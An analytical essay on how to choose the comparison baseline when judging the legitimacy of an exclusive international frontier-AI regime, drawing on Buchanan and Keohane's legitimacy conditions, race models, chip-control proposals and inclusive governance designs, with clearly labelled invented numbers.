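# Choosing the baseline for judging whether an exclusive AI regime is legitimate

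## The comparative-benefit test and the question it leaves open

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. An exclusive AI regime is an international arrangement under which member states may develop frontier AI and excluded states may not. Because the regime treats states unequally, its defenders owe the excluded states a reason to tolerate it. One common reason is that the regime is legitimate because it does better than the feasible alternatives.

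The baseline is the situation on the other side of that comparison. It is often a counterfactual, a description of what would have happened if the regime had never existed. It can also be the situation before the regime began, a different institution that governments could have built instead, or what a state had a right to, regardless of what would have happened.

The same policy can count as a gain or a loss depending on the baseline. Suppose a mid-sized country loses the right to buy advanced AI chips. It is worse off than it was last year, when it bought them freely, and worse off than it would have been under an agreement that let it in. But it may have lost nothing and gained some safety compared with a future in which rival powers race each other and hoard the chips anyway.

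### A chip agreement and an allied project

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, sets out what a regime of this kind might look like. He starts from the fact that training a frontier system takes a very large number of specialised chips, and the companies that dominate their production are concentrated in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. New generations of chips replace old ones so quickly that a buyer cannot rely on a stockpile. Whoever controls the supply can therefore influence who trains frontier models.

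Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would use this control to make access to the most advanced chips depend on compliance with common safeguards. Governments would first regulate frontier development at home, for instance by requiring companies to give notice of large training runs, assess the risks, guard the models against theft and share safety test results. An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would set the common safeguards and check whether states comply. The parties would then refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant. The precedent is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), whose parties may not export nuclear material or processing equipment to states outside the Atomic Energy Agency's safeguards. The restriction would cover a small class of goods (Belfield and his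 co-authors estimate that state-of-the-art AI chips make up less than 1% of all high-end chips), and a state that later complied could regain access.

On this description any state can qualify by regulating well, but two other parts of the plan limit who can take part. Belfield thinks the agency is more likely to be a body of US allies without China than one that includes it. He also proposes a joint project to build frontier AI, a "US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership", in which the US government, allied democracies and leading Western companies would pool money for computing clusters that may cost hundreds of billions of dollars. The US government would probably make the decisions after notifying or consulting its allies. At a late stage, chipmakers might sell their newest products to the project first, or even exclusively. Belfield regards a joint project with China as neither feasible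 nor desirable, mainly because of the risk of espionage and theft. He discusses poorer countries in a footnote, which sets out the argument that everyone should share the benefits of AI because everyone bears some of the risk. He observes there that many international agreements look more like deals than acts of fairness, and he leaves the bargaining power of the Global South to further research. Together, the agency and the joint project amount to an exclusive AI regime.

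Belfield writes that nobody can assess the costs, benefits and risks of such a project in isolation. Since start-ups, universities and open-source groups cannot pay for clusters of this size, he sees "only three alternatives": a project run by a large technology company, a project run by a single national government, and the allied one. He ranks the three on seven properties. The allied project comes first on five (legitimacy, safety, being non-adversarial, peacefulness and resistance to misuse), second to a national project on security, and last on feasibility. He bases these rankings on judgement, defends them in a few paragraphs, and does not claim to settle the debate.

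Belfield's ranking compares the allied project with only two alternatives, a lone company and a lone government, both Western. Beside these, a coalition of democracies looks broad and restrained. The ranking leaves out a regime open to all states on equal terms and a worldwide halt to frontier development. A reader in Beijing or Nairobi could therefore accept every rank Belfield assigns and still not know whether the project is better than the arrangement they would have asked for.

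Belfield judges the chip agreement against a different baseline, the US-led export controls in place since October 2022. He grants that critics may accuse the agreement, as they have accused the NPT, of "setting up an unfair divide" between those who may have a dangerous capability and those who may not, and that China could see it as hostile. He answers that the controls already cut China off from advanced chips, and that the agreement would at least offer a way back in. That is a fair point if the export controls are the right baseline. Someone who compares the agreement with the open chip market of early 2022 will see no improvement, and will notice that the agreement's prospective members imposed the controls.

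### Legitimacy as the right to rule

We need an account of legitimacy to judge whether such a comparison can make a regime legitimate. In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane (2006) gave one for institutions such as the World Trade Organization (WTO) and the UN Security Council, which issue rules to states without being governments. They called an institution legitimate in the sociological sense when people widely believe it has the right to rule, and in the normative sense when it does have that right. In Belfield's ranking, a legitimate process is one that people can and do widely accept as fair or right and that spreads the benefits broadly, so his use of the word depends partly on acceptance. The comparative defence of an exclusive regime needs the normative sense, because its supporters want to say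 that excluded states ought to respect the regime, whether or not they currently do.

Ruling, in this account, includes making rules and trying to secure compliance by penalizing disobedience or rewarding obedience. Withholding chips from a state that fails an inspection would count. For officials to have the right to rule, they must be morally justified in making and enforcing the rules, and the people or states subject to the rules must have "content-independent" reasons to comply, or at least not to interfere. These are reasons that hold whether or not one likes the particular rule. A club member who agreed to the club's rules, for example, has such a reason to follow even a silly one. If an exclusive AI regime had the right to rule, an excluded state would have a moral reason not to undermine it, for example by smuggling chips, even if it thought the chip rule was a bad one. That is a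 lot to ask of a state that gave no consent, and much of the justification has to come from comparing the regime with the alternatives.

Buchanan and Keohane do not think that the consent of states can establish an institution's legitimacy instead. Many governments are undemocratic and abuse their own citizens, and in their view such governments have no legitimacy to pass on to an institution by agreeing to it. Requiring every state's agreement would also give tyrannies a veto. They do treat the ongoing consent of democratic states that respect rights as a presumptive requirement, but not as a sufficient one, partly because weak democracies often have no practical choice but to join an institution that everyone else has joined. An authoritarian government's refusal to accept an AI regime would therefore count for little by itself, while steady opposition from excluded democracies would count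 for a good deal.

They also distinguish legitimacy from self-interest and justice. An institution can have the right to rule even if it does not serve the rational self-interest of everyone under it, so a regime is not illegitimate merely because an excluded state has lost out. Legitimacy also demands less than justice. People disagree about what justice requires, and if they withheld support from every institution that fell short of it, they would lose the institutions through which the world might become more just.

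Buchanan and Keohane set three substantive conditions. An institution is minimally morally acceptable if it does not persist in serious injustices, especially violations of the least controversial human rights, such as physical security and subsistence. It has institutional integrity if its conduct roughly matches its own procedures and stated goals. The UN's Oil-for-Food programme in Iraq lacked this integrity, since more than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks and UN bodies did not follow the prescribed procedures for accountability. The defence of an exclusive AI regime rests on the third condition, comparative benefit. Buchanan and Keohane also require information and openness, so that outsiders can judge whether an institution meets the three conditions.

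Buchanan and Keohane treat their conditions as "counting principles", a phrase borrowed from John Rawls: the more of them an institution satisfies, and the more fully, the stronger its claim to legitimacy. Failing one condition is therefore not automatically fatal. Choe (2012), in *Just International Normative Structure*, objected that the result reads like an account of good governance and gives no clear standard for deciding whether an institution is legitimate. Buchanan and Keohane had disclaimed any timeless set of necessary and sufficient conditions, so the objection does not show that they made an error, but it does identify a problem for anyone applying their standard. A regime that does poorly on comparative benefit and well on integrity has a middling claim to rule, and the standard sets no threshold for deciding whether that claim is strong enough.

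### Two comparators in one condition

Buchanan and Keohane call comparative benefit "relatively straightforward". Their paragraph on it, however, contains two different comparisons.

One formulation of the test compares an institution with its absence. The basic reason to treat an institution's rules as binding, they write, is that it provides "benefits that cannot otherwise be obtained". In their closing summary, an institution that meets the condition likewise supplies goods that are not readily available without it. For frontier AI, this suggests comparing the regime with uncoordinated competition. If states would otherwise race, and the regime reduces the danger of the race, it supplies something that nobody could get without it.

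In the other, the alternative is a better institution. Legitimacy comes into question, they say, if there is "an institutional alternative, providing significantly greater benefits, that is feasible", that states could reach without excessive transition costs, and that is itself minimally acceptable morally. Here it is not enough for an exclusive regime to be better than the race. Its defender must also show that no regime with wider membership, and no jointly enforced halt, would do significantly better while remaining within reach. How much the result depends on the meaning of "feasible" is a large, separate question.

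An institution can be better than no institution and still be worse than an alternative. A monopoly ferry, for example, is better than no ferry but may be much worse than a bridge the town could afford. Most of the disagreement over exclusive AI regimes comes from this difference in baseline, since one side compares the regime with the race and the other compares it with an arrangement that would have included them. An alternative counts only if it is more than slightly better and can be reached without ruinous effort. Buchanan and Keohane say that legitimacy is not optimal efficiency and that institutional stability has a value of its own. They add that an institution that stays inferior when it could take steps to become significantly more effective casts doubt on the competence or sincerity of the people running it. A regime that kept states out for years after the safety reasons for doing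 so had lapsed would invite that doubt.

Buchanan and Keohane allow that an institution might fail one or two of the substantive conditions and still be legitimate in extraordinary circumstances, for instance when the non-institutional alternative is "sufficiently grim", no institutional alternative is feasible and accessible, and there is reason to believe that the institution has the resources and the political will to correct its defect. An advocate of the exclusive regime might excuse a good deal of unfairness or secrecy on the first ground, since a race towards systems that could cause a global catastrophe is about as grim as alternatives get. But the advocate would also have to rule out the inclusive regime and produce evidence that the members intend to repair what is wrong with their own. The examples in the essay also suggest that the exception is limited. An institution without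 integrity might pass if it gives important protection to basic human rights and the alternatives are even less acceptable, but success in gradually freeing trade would not excuse an institution that abuses human rights.

Buchanan later generalised the same idea in his 2013 book *The Heart of Human Rights*, as Maffettone and Ulas (2019) explain in *Legitimacy, Metacoordination and Context-Dependence*. An institution can coordinate behaviour without excessive burdens only if enough people give it a certain respect, and they will do that only if they converge on public standards for deciding which institutions deserve it. Judgements of legitimacy exist to solve this second coordination problem, which Buchanan calls metacoordination. He holds that people should expect more from an institution than some benefit over having no institution, but that it would be unreasonable to expect full justice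 or the best possible performance. If that is right, it is not enough for a defender of an exclusive AI regime to show that it beats a race, or for a critic to show that a perfect regime would be fairer. The view does not settle where the baseline lies between these limits. Maffettone and Ulas point out that it also does not specify who should take part in the convergence.

### Benefit for whom

The political theorist Johan Karlsson Schaffer raises a more basic objection in a 2010 conference paper, *The politics of legitimacy in international institutions*. He notes that Buchanan and Keohane never say whose benefit counts, or how to weigh one party's gain against another's loss. His example is an agreement to prevent irregular migration. It might serve governments in both the rich countries migrants want to reach and the poor countries they leave, but do real harm to the migrants and to wider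 populations on both sides. A different agreement might reverse the gains and losses. No amount of information about the two agreements will show which has the greater "comparative benefit" until somebody decides how to weigh the parties. He concludes that Buchanan and Keohane mistake a political conflict over outcomes for a lack of knowledge.

In the original essay, Buchanan and Keohane respond to the complaint that rich countries dominate global institutions and take an unjustifiably large share of the benefits. They agree that respect for basic human rights does not answer this complaint, but they leave a rule of fair shares out of their standard because people disagree about what fairness is, whether it requires equality, and equality of what. A standard that included one contested answer could not attract support from people who hold another. They instead require that an institution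 remain open to informed challenge, including over its goals and whom it must answer to.

Leaving the weights open to debate answers the charge of overlooking the disagreement, but it is less helpful to someone who needs a verdict now. An excluded state would have to live under rules already in force while it waited for the debate to be settled. Anyone who claims in the meantime that the regime brings a net benefit is already using some set of weights, whether or not they have written it down.

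### An illustrative comparison

A small numerical example makes the difficulty concrete. The numbers are invented and estimate nothing. Suppose that the world consists of three groups: member states (M), excluded states that could develop frontier AI themselves (E), and poorer states that could not do so soon under any arrangement (P). Each group receives some benefit from AI if no catastrophe occurs and nothing if one does. The expected value of an arrangement for a group is then

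value = (1 − probability of catastrophe) × benefit.

If a race has a 20% chance of catastrophe and otherwise gives the members a benefit of 100, its value to them is 0.8 × 100 = 80. The exclusive regime cuts the risk to 5%, because fewer developers compete, and shifts benefits from E to M. An inclusive regime is slightly riskier than the exclusive one but spreads the benefits more widely. A halt is the safest of the four options but gives up much of what AI could bring.

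*Illustrative table (invented numbers)*

| Arrangement | Probability of catastrophe | Benefit if none occurs (M / E / P) | Value to M | Value to E | Value to P | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 20% | 100 / 70 / 40 | 80 | 56 | 32 | 168 |
| Exclusive regime | 5% | 110 / 50 / 40 | 104.5 | 47.5 | 38 | 190 |
| Inclusive regime | 8% | 95 / 75 / 55 | 87.4 | 69 | 50.6 | 207 |
| Global halt | 1% | 60 / 55 / 38 | 59.4 | 54.5 | 37.6 | 151.5 |

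The exclusive regime passes with the race as the baseline, because the total rises from 168 to 190 and the poorer states gain along with the members. Its total also exceeds the halt's, by a wider margin, but is below the inclusive regime's 207. The race is the non-institutional alternative in Buchanan and Keohane's sense, while an inclusive regime or an enforced halt would each be a rival institution. The exclusive regime therefore provides a benefit over having no institution, but less than the inclusive regime would. Whether it fails the test for that reason depends on Buchanan and Keohane's qualifiers. The inclusive total is about 9% higher, and they give no threshold for "significantly greater". If the inclusive regime is not feasible, it drops out of the comparison, and the exclusive regime has the highest total of those that remain.

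The results differ for the capable excluded states (column E), which get 47.5 under the exclusive regime, 56 in the race, 69 under inclusion and 54.5 under the halt. They are worse off under exclusion than under any of the three baselines, even though exclusion has made the world much safer than the race would have. The members do better under exclusion than under anything else in the table, so they have little reason of their own to seek a different arrangement. The poorer states also do better under exclusion than in the race, are nearly indifferent between exclusion and the halt, and would gain most from inclusion.

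These verdicts also depend on how dangerous the race is. If the other numbers stay fixed, the exclusive regime has a higher total than the race whenever the race carries more than about a 10% chance of catastrophe, but E prefers exclusion only if that chance exceeds about 32%. Between those two figures, the regime is better for the world in total, but the states most able to defy it would have been better off in the race.

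## The case for comparing with an uncoordinated AI race

Defenders of an exclusive AI regime often argue that the only real alternative is a race. Without the regime, they say, states would compete to build frontier AI first and would take risks that none of them would accept in calmer conditions. They believe a regime should be judged by the difference it makes, and so should be compared with what would happen without it rather than with a fairer arrangement that no government is going to build.

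This position combines a moral claim about which comparison counts with a prediction about how states would behave without the regime. The moral claim fits the half of Buchanan and Keohane's test that requires an institution to provide benefits nobody could get without it. The prediction needs separate evidence, because if states would hold back on their own, defenders are crediting the regime with safety the world would have had anyway.

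### Why states might race

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe the pressures that push states to race for superintelligence, meaning AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They start from a world with no central authority, where each state must provide its own security. A state that alone had superintelligence might be able to locate its rivals' nuclear submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defence that works, and so escape the threat of nuclear retaliation. Even without such a breakthrough, AI agents that do the work of skilled employees would turn chips into economic power. A government that believes this will not want a rival to gain these advantages first.

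Fear of losing also makes a government accept more danger. In the Cold War, the slogan "Better dead than Red" implied that defeat was worse than the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and colleagues think officials in an AI race could reason the same way and tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of their systems. They contrast this with the Manhattan Project, where some scientists feared that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable probability at three in a million, and the test went ahead because calculations put the risk below that.

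Proponents of this baseline do not expect promises to prevent a race. Under a voluntary moratorium, the major powers would agree to stop work once a model showed a hazardous ability, such as hacking, but militaries want such abilities. A treaty without verification would do no better, because each side would suspect the other of working in secret and would keep working too.

Hendrycks and colleagues oppose proliferation because each additional holder of dangerous AI adds to the risk, and defenders of an exclusive regime can borrow this reasoning. They argue that AI often favours the attacker. An engineered pathogen spreads by itself while a cure takes time to develop, and the software that runs power grids and water systems can go unpatched for years. One person who releases a capable AI agent without safeguards could cause a catastrophe. Like Belfield, they would limit the number of holders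 by controlling advanced chips, which they would treat like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence that identifies each chip and its recipient, inspectors would check the chips' locations against the records, and the chips could report their location and shut down if smuggled abroad.

The strategy is narrower than an exclusive regime, however. Its non-proliferation rules target "rogue actors", by which the three mean terrorist groups and small pariah states, so the rules would not apply to most countries. In practice the distinction may be less clear, since their example of smuggling is a facility in Singapore that reroutes chips to China. They also reject a US government project to win a monopoly on superintelligence, because they think China would not wait for it to succeed.

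*Superintelligence Strategy* describes the world without a treaty as a standoff rather than a free race, and calls this existing standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Any state that makes a bid for dominance can expect its rivals to spy on the project, corrupt its training runs, attack its power supply or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. According to the paper, this threat will hold states back and perhaps postpone superintelligence, much as mutual assured destruction restrained the nuclear powers.

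A defender who relies on *Superintelligence Strategy* for the motive to race therefore also has to deal with its forecast of mutual deterrence, which would be slower than a race but might be more likely to end in war. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025), who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours a global halt, rate the risks of both paths. Under the threat of sabotage, they rate the risk of losing control of AI as medium, misuse as low and war as high. If governments leave AI mostly to private companies, as they do now, they rate loss of control and misuse as high risks and war as a medium one. These ratings are opinions, but they show that "no regime" covers several futures with different dangers.

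### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of how the motive described above affects safety. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

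Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The importance of ability relative to risk-taking is µ. When µ is small, a team can advance much faster in the race by skimping on precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing its own safety level alone. The simplest case is one in which no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. Suppose all the teams choose the same *s*, and one of them cuts its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning goes up by ε/µ. Winning is worth *es* more to it than watching a rival win, so the cut brings a gain of ε*es*/µ. But the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that event it has made a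 disaster more likely by ε, which costs it ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

s = µ/(en), so the probability of disaster = 1 − µ/(en)

This holds when µ is smaller than *en*. When µ is larger, cutting corners does not pay and every team chooses total safety.

The teams have more information in the other two cases. In one, each team knows only its own capability, and in the other, each knows every team's capability. The table gives the results for µ = 1, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

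*Probability of disaster when µ = 1*

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams mean more danger in every column. Of these results, this one most helps the case for the exclusive regime, because the regime's purpose is to reduce the number of developers. A developer with no rivals would have no reason to cut corners, and Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge. But extra teams make the race safer when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. With µ = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the risk falls from 3% for two teams to about 1.3% for five. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and a weak team is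 less likely to win when there are more teams.

Enmity between teams matters as much as the number of teams. In the first column, the risk depends only on the product of the two, so four teams with an enmity of 0.5 run the same 50% risk as two teams with an enmity of 1. A regime that halved the number of developers but doubled the hostility between those that remained would therefore leave the risk unchanged. If the regime antagonised a state that could build frontier AI anyway, the risk would rise, because hostility would increase while the number of racers stayed the same.

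Information also makes the race more dangerous. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leader that learns a rival is close behind has a reason to drop precautions. The race is safest when no team knows its own capability or its rivals'. Whether it is more dangerous for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on enmity. At *e* = 0.5 and µ = 1, it is safer for them to know everyone's.

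These percentages are not estimates of real risk, because nobody has measured µ or *e*. The model also leaves out sabotage, war and negotiation. It excludes enmity above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory, although the slogan "Better dead than Red" expresses a preference close to that. The model gives good reason to think that competition erodes safety, but it cannot be used to estimate by how much.

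### When information and bargaining reduce the danger

Later work complicates the finding about information. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models states racing to deploy a powerful military technology that might cause a disaster for all of them. In the model, revealing rivals' capabilities can lower or raise the risk. States may learn that they are far apart and compete less, or they may learn that the race is close, which makes it more dangerous. Keeping states ignorant of each other's capabilities is therefore not always safer, and a regime's inspections could reduce or increase the risk depending on how close the race is.

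Emery-Xu and colleagues also found that races are usually more dangerous when they are more decisive, that is, when a small lead in performance greatly increases the probability of winning. How bad the race baseline is therefore depends partly on how much advantage a small lead in frontier AI brings. Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, doubts in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) that it brings much. He notes that the performance gap between US and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months, and concludes that AI capabilities spread too quickly for anyone to stay ahead for long. If he is right, there is less reason to enter a race. But a race already under way could still be dangerous, because a two percent gap means that the rivals are close, and in the full-information version of the earlier model a close rival makes the leader careless.

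Rivals might also strike a deal without excluding anyone by force. *IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) studies a pact in which the trailing state agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact can enforce itself because the trailing state can resume racing if the leader breaks the agreement. When the rewards of pre-eminence are high, though, the pact prevents a race only if the gap between the two states is neither too large nor too small. Some rivals, but not all, could therefore avoid a race without an exclusive regime.

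### Do the same assumptions favour restraint?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) disputes the prediction of a race using assumptions that advocates of racing share. It accepts, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival. It then argues that a government with these beliefs and priorities would prefer that nobody raced.

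The first reason given for this comparison is that a race could lead to war. If superintelligence could cancel a nuclear deterrent, a rival would see a project to build it as a threat to its existence and might attack before the project was finished. A racing state could avoid an attack if its rival did not grasp what was at stake, but then the rival would not be racing and there would be no need to hurry. The state could try to keep the project secret, but enormous data centres are hard to hide. Or the rival might hold off because it expected to win, but that implies a race so close that neither side has time for safety.

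The second reason is that a technology that could overwhelm a superpower's military would be just as dangerous to its owner if it slipped out of control. To give a decisive advantage, it would also have to improve very fast, since slow improvement would let others catch up or intervene. Fast improvement leaves little time to work out how to control it. The third reason is that the few people in charge of such a system would have a decisive advantage over everyone else in their own country, so an American victory might destroy the liberal democracy it was meant to protect.

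Katzke and Futerman conclude that states deciding whether to race on AI face a trust dilemma, and that people who think a race is inevitable have mistaken it for a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, whereas in a trust dilemma, each side wants to race only if it expects the other to. Katzke and Futerman illustrate the trust dilemma with a game in which each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

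Let *p* be the probability that one state assigns to its rival holding back. The state's expected payoff is 10*p* if it holds back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, if it races. Holding back is therefore better whenever *p* is above 1/9, or about 11%. With these payoffs, verification could be quite poor and still provide the trust needed for a state to hold back.

But the conclusion depends heavily on valuing racing alone at 2. If it were worth 9, a state would need to be at least 50% confident in its rival. If it were worth more than 10, racing would be the best choice whatever the rival did, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma after all. The underlying disagreement between Katzke and Futerman and the people they criticise is about what the winner of a race would gain. A leader who expects to control superintelligence, avoid a war and keep the constitution intact will value racing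 alone at far more than 2. The three dangers are reasons to think such a leader is mistaken, but whether there is a race depends on what the leader believes.

The argument against the race baseline has two other limits. First, Katzke and Futerman think arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, because military and civilian uses are so hard to tell apart. They expect it to work only for superintelligence projects, so competition over less extreme frontier systems would continue. Second, the restraint they hope for depends on an agreement with verification, which is itself an institution. They have therefore identified an alternative to the exclusive regime more than they have shown what would happen if governments set up nothing.

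### Is there a race?

The prediction also has to fit what states are doing. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung warn that a state that races could lose, provoke a war, or lose control of what it has built. They fear the last most, since it could mean that nobody wins. These dangers support the regime's defenders, who argue that a race would be terrible.

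But Rendall and colleagues doubt that the race has begun. They do not yet see secrecy and technology controls on the level of the nuclear arms race, and China is not, at least in public, talking or acting as if it wanted to beat the United States to superintelligence. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who describes the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance as "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Washington has also acted inconsistently. It has repeatedly loosened its chip controls and now allows Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which is hard to reconcile with a race for survival.

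This evidence covers only what governments do in public, and a government racing in secret would look much the same from outside, at least for a while. There is also plenty of open rivalry. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence, and President Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" China may be competing hard in chips and commercial AI without aiming at superintelligence. The evidence counts strongly against the claim that both powers are already racing to build superintelligence, but it is only weak evidence that they won't start.

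No exclusive regime for frontier AI existed in late 2026, so the restraint at that time gives some idea of what happens without one. AI companies had paused some of their own work, the White House had a voluntary accord, the United States and China had a dialogue on AI, and the European Union had enforcement powers. A world with these measures is not in an *uncoordinated* race, but the companies could end their pauses when they chose, the accord was not binding, and the dialogue was only a way to talk. The EU could compel developers to obey its rules, but it had no say over what the US and Chinese governments built for themselves.

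The path without a regime is therefore better described as "competition with partial restraint, most of it revocable" than as an "uncoordinated race". A defender who compares the regime with an all-out race overstates how much safety it adds, because some of that safety would exist anyway. Some exclusion would exist anyway too, since US chip controls already limit what China can buy and so restrict its freedom to compete.

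### Will voluntary restraint last?

The defender's best reply is that a regime would last for decades, and the state of the world in one year is a poor guide to what would happen over that time. Restraint is easy while superintelligence is still a theory. It becomes harder when a rival seems close to building it, which is also when restraint matters most. Rendall and colleagues themselves warn that China may feel compelled to race if the belief that there is a race becomes widespread. They also point to the "unilateralist's curse": when many actors can each go ahead alone, the least cautious one decides the outcome for everyone, even if most of the others are careful.

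The idea of an AI race already creates political pressure against restraint. Abiri documents how officials and companies use competition with China as an argument against safety rules. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state-level AI regulation, and supporters warned that the United States would lose the AI race without it. The ban did not pass, but anyone who wants to abandon a commitment can still use the argument. A forecast has to allow for bad choices, so it should account for this pressure even if, as critics may argue, the countries citing the race are the ones choosing to run it.

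The invented numbers from the previous section show how strong this reply is. With those numbers, the regime had a higher total value than the race if the race's chance of catastrophe was above about 10% (more exactly, 9.5%). Suppose that voluntary restraint would lower the risk to 6% if it lasted, that its collapse would return the risk to the race's 20%, and that the benefits of AI would be the same as in the race either way. If restraint had a 75% chance of lasting, the average risk would be 0.75 × 6% + 0.25 × 20% = 9.5%, which is the break-even point. If restraint were any less likely to last, the regime would have the higher total value, so its defender would only need to show that the chance of a race was slightly more than one in four.

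The capable excluded states would still not be persuaded. In that example, they preferred exclusion only when the alternative carried a risk above 32%, and even the full race carries less risk than that. They could also reply to the defender that governments that would abandon a voluntary accord under pressure might abandon the regime's safety rules under the same pressure, and that a fair forecast would have to include that possibility.

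## The case for comparing with an inclusive regime

The race baseline makes sense if governments cannot cooperate, but an exclusive AI regime requires a lot of cooperation. Its members have to agree on export rules, keep track of chips and check one another's compliance. Critics of exclusion argue that if governments can do all that, the regime should be compared with one that has a wider membership. Showing that the exclusive regime is better than anarchy establishes only that the world needs some institution, which could be an inclusive one.

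Comparing with an inclusive regime is the more demanding of the two comparisons in Buchanan and Keohane's test, and it has some technical support. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) compares several kinds of regime and finds that many of them need the same tools, such as tracking advanced chips and making sellers check who their customers are. Governments that had built an exclusive regime would therefore already have many of the tools for an inclusive one. They might still lack the agreement, since ten friendly governments can settle things that 193 cannot. Whether a refusal by Washington or Beijing would rule out inclusion altogether is a question of feasibility.

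### Three designs

An inclusive regime can mean different things. In the most literal version, every state joins on equal terms and follows the same rules. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a regime that could work this way, which they call International Verification. States and companies may develop AI up to common limits. An international agency monitors the work and enforces the limits, for instance by making large training runs impossible without its permission. Inspectors would enter American and Chinese data centres too, whereas under the NPT the recognised nuclear powers escape most of the inspections that other states accept. It is less clear how governments would share control of the agency. Such bodies often reflect the balance of power at their founding, and other states contest them more as that balance shifts.

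The demand for equal standing has support in China. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), drafted mainly at institutes in Beijing, proposes a framework centred on the UN. It calls in one heading for "the Equality of Development and Application of AI for All Countries", and blames export controls for reducing the scope for cooperation.

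In *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, a paper for the ICT4Peace Foundation, Stauffacher (2026) proposes giving every country a voice but setting binding rules only for the most powerful AI systems. He takes the idea from banking regulation. After the 2008 financial crisis, governments set common rules for banks whose collapse could bring down the global financial system, while each country kept regulating its other banks as it chose.

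His plan has three layers:

- **A binding core** covers loss of human control and the misuse of AI for biological, cyber or military harm. It applies only to systems that take roughly 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ computing operations to train and have shown capabilities well beyond earlier ones. That is ten to a hundred times the amount of computing at which EU law presumes a systemic risk.
- **Voluntary cooperation** covers matters such as testing methods and incident reports.
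- **National discretion** covers everything else.

Any country may develop frontier AI under this plan, and the same duties apply to American, Chinese, European and openly released models. Governments would negotiate the binding core in the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and a UN scientific panel would review the threshold. The plan is weakest on verification. Stauffacher assigns testing and reporting standards to existing bodies, such as the OECD and the network of national AI safety institutes, but his institutional plan includes no inspectorate. He also thinks most countries will reject any binding regime that comes without access to the technology, because it would look as if the leaders were trying to stop others from catching up. He therefore wants shared regional computing centres, public money for open models, and help for countries to adapt those models.

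A third design is joint development by states outside the two leading powers. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) propose it to "bridge powers", countries that have their own researchers, data and chips but not enough to stay at the frontier alone, in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, a memo hosted by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. They estimate that the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the EU 5%. A bridge power can buy American or Chinese systems and risk losing access to them, or it can use them less and fall behind. Together, these countries have more resources. Of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China.

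The partners would build the models together and probably license them among themselves. Member governments would oversee the project, but appointed managers would run it so that it does not stall waiting for consensus. The memo commits the project to responsible development but does not provide for an outside verifier. The project would help the capable states that an American-led regime leaves out, but it is still exclusive, because most poor countries have little to pool and would probably join as research partners, if at all.

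*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) discusses a joint project that could include adversaries, called a "CERN for AI" after the European physics laboratory. Participants could withhold investment if they thought the project unsafe, which might stabilise an arms race. But an oppressive government might take control of the organisation, and there is no broad agreement on how to govern it.

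### The UN process so far

Nearly every state can argue about such designs at the UN. Earlier efforts involved far fewer states. In 2024, the UN found that only the G7 countries were party to all seven of the most important international AI initiatives, while at least a hundred states were party to none (Chesterman 2026, *Architecture Without an Architect*).

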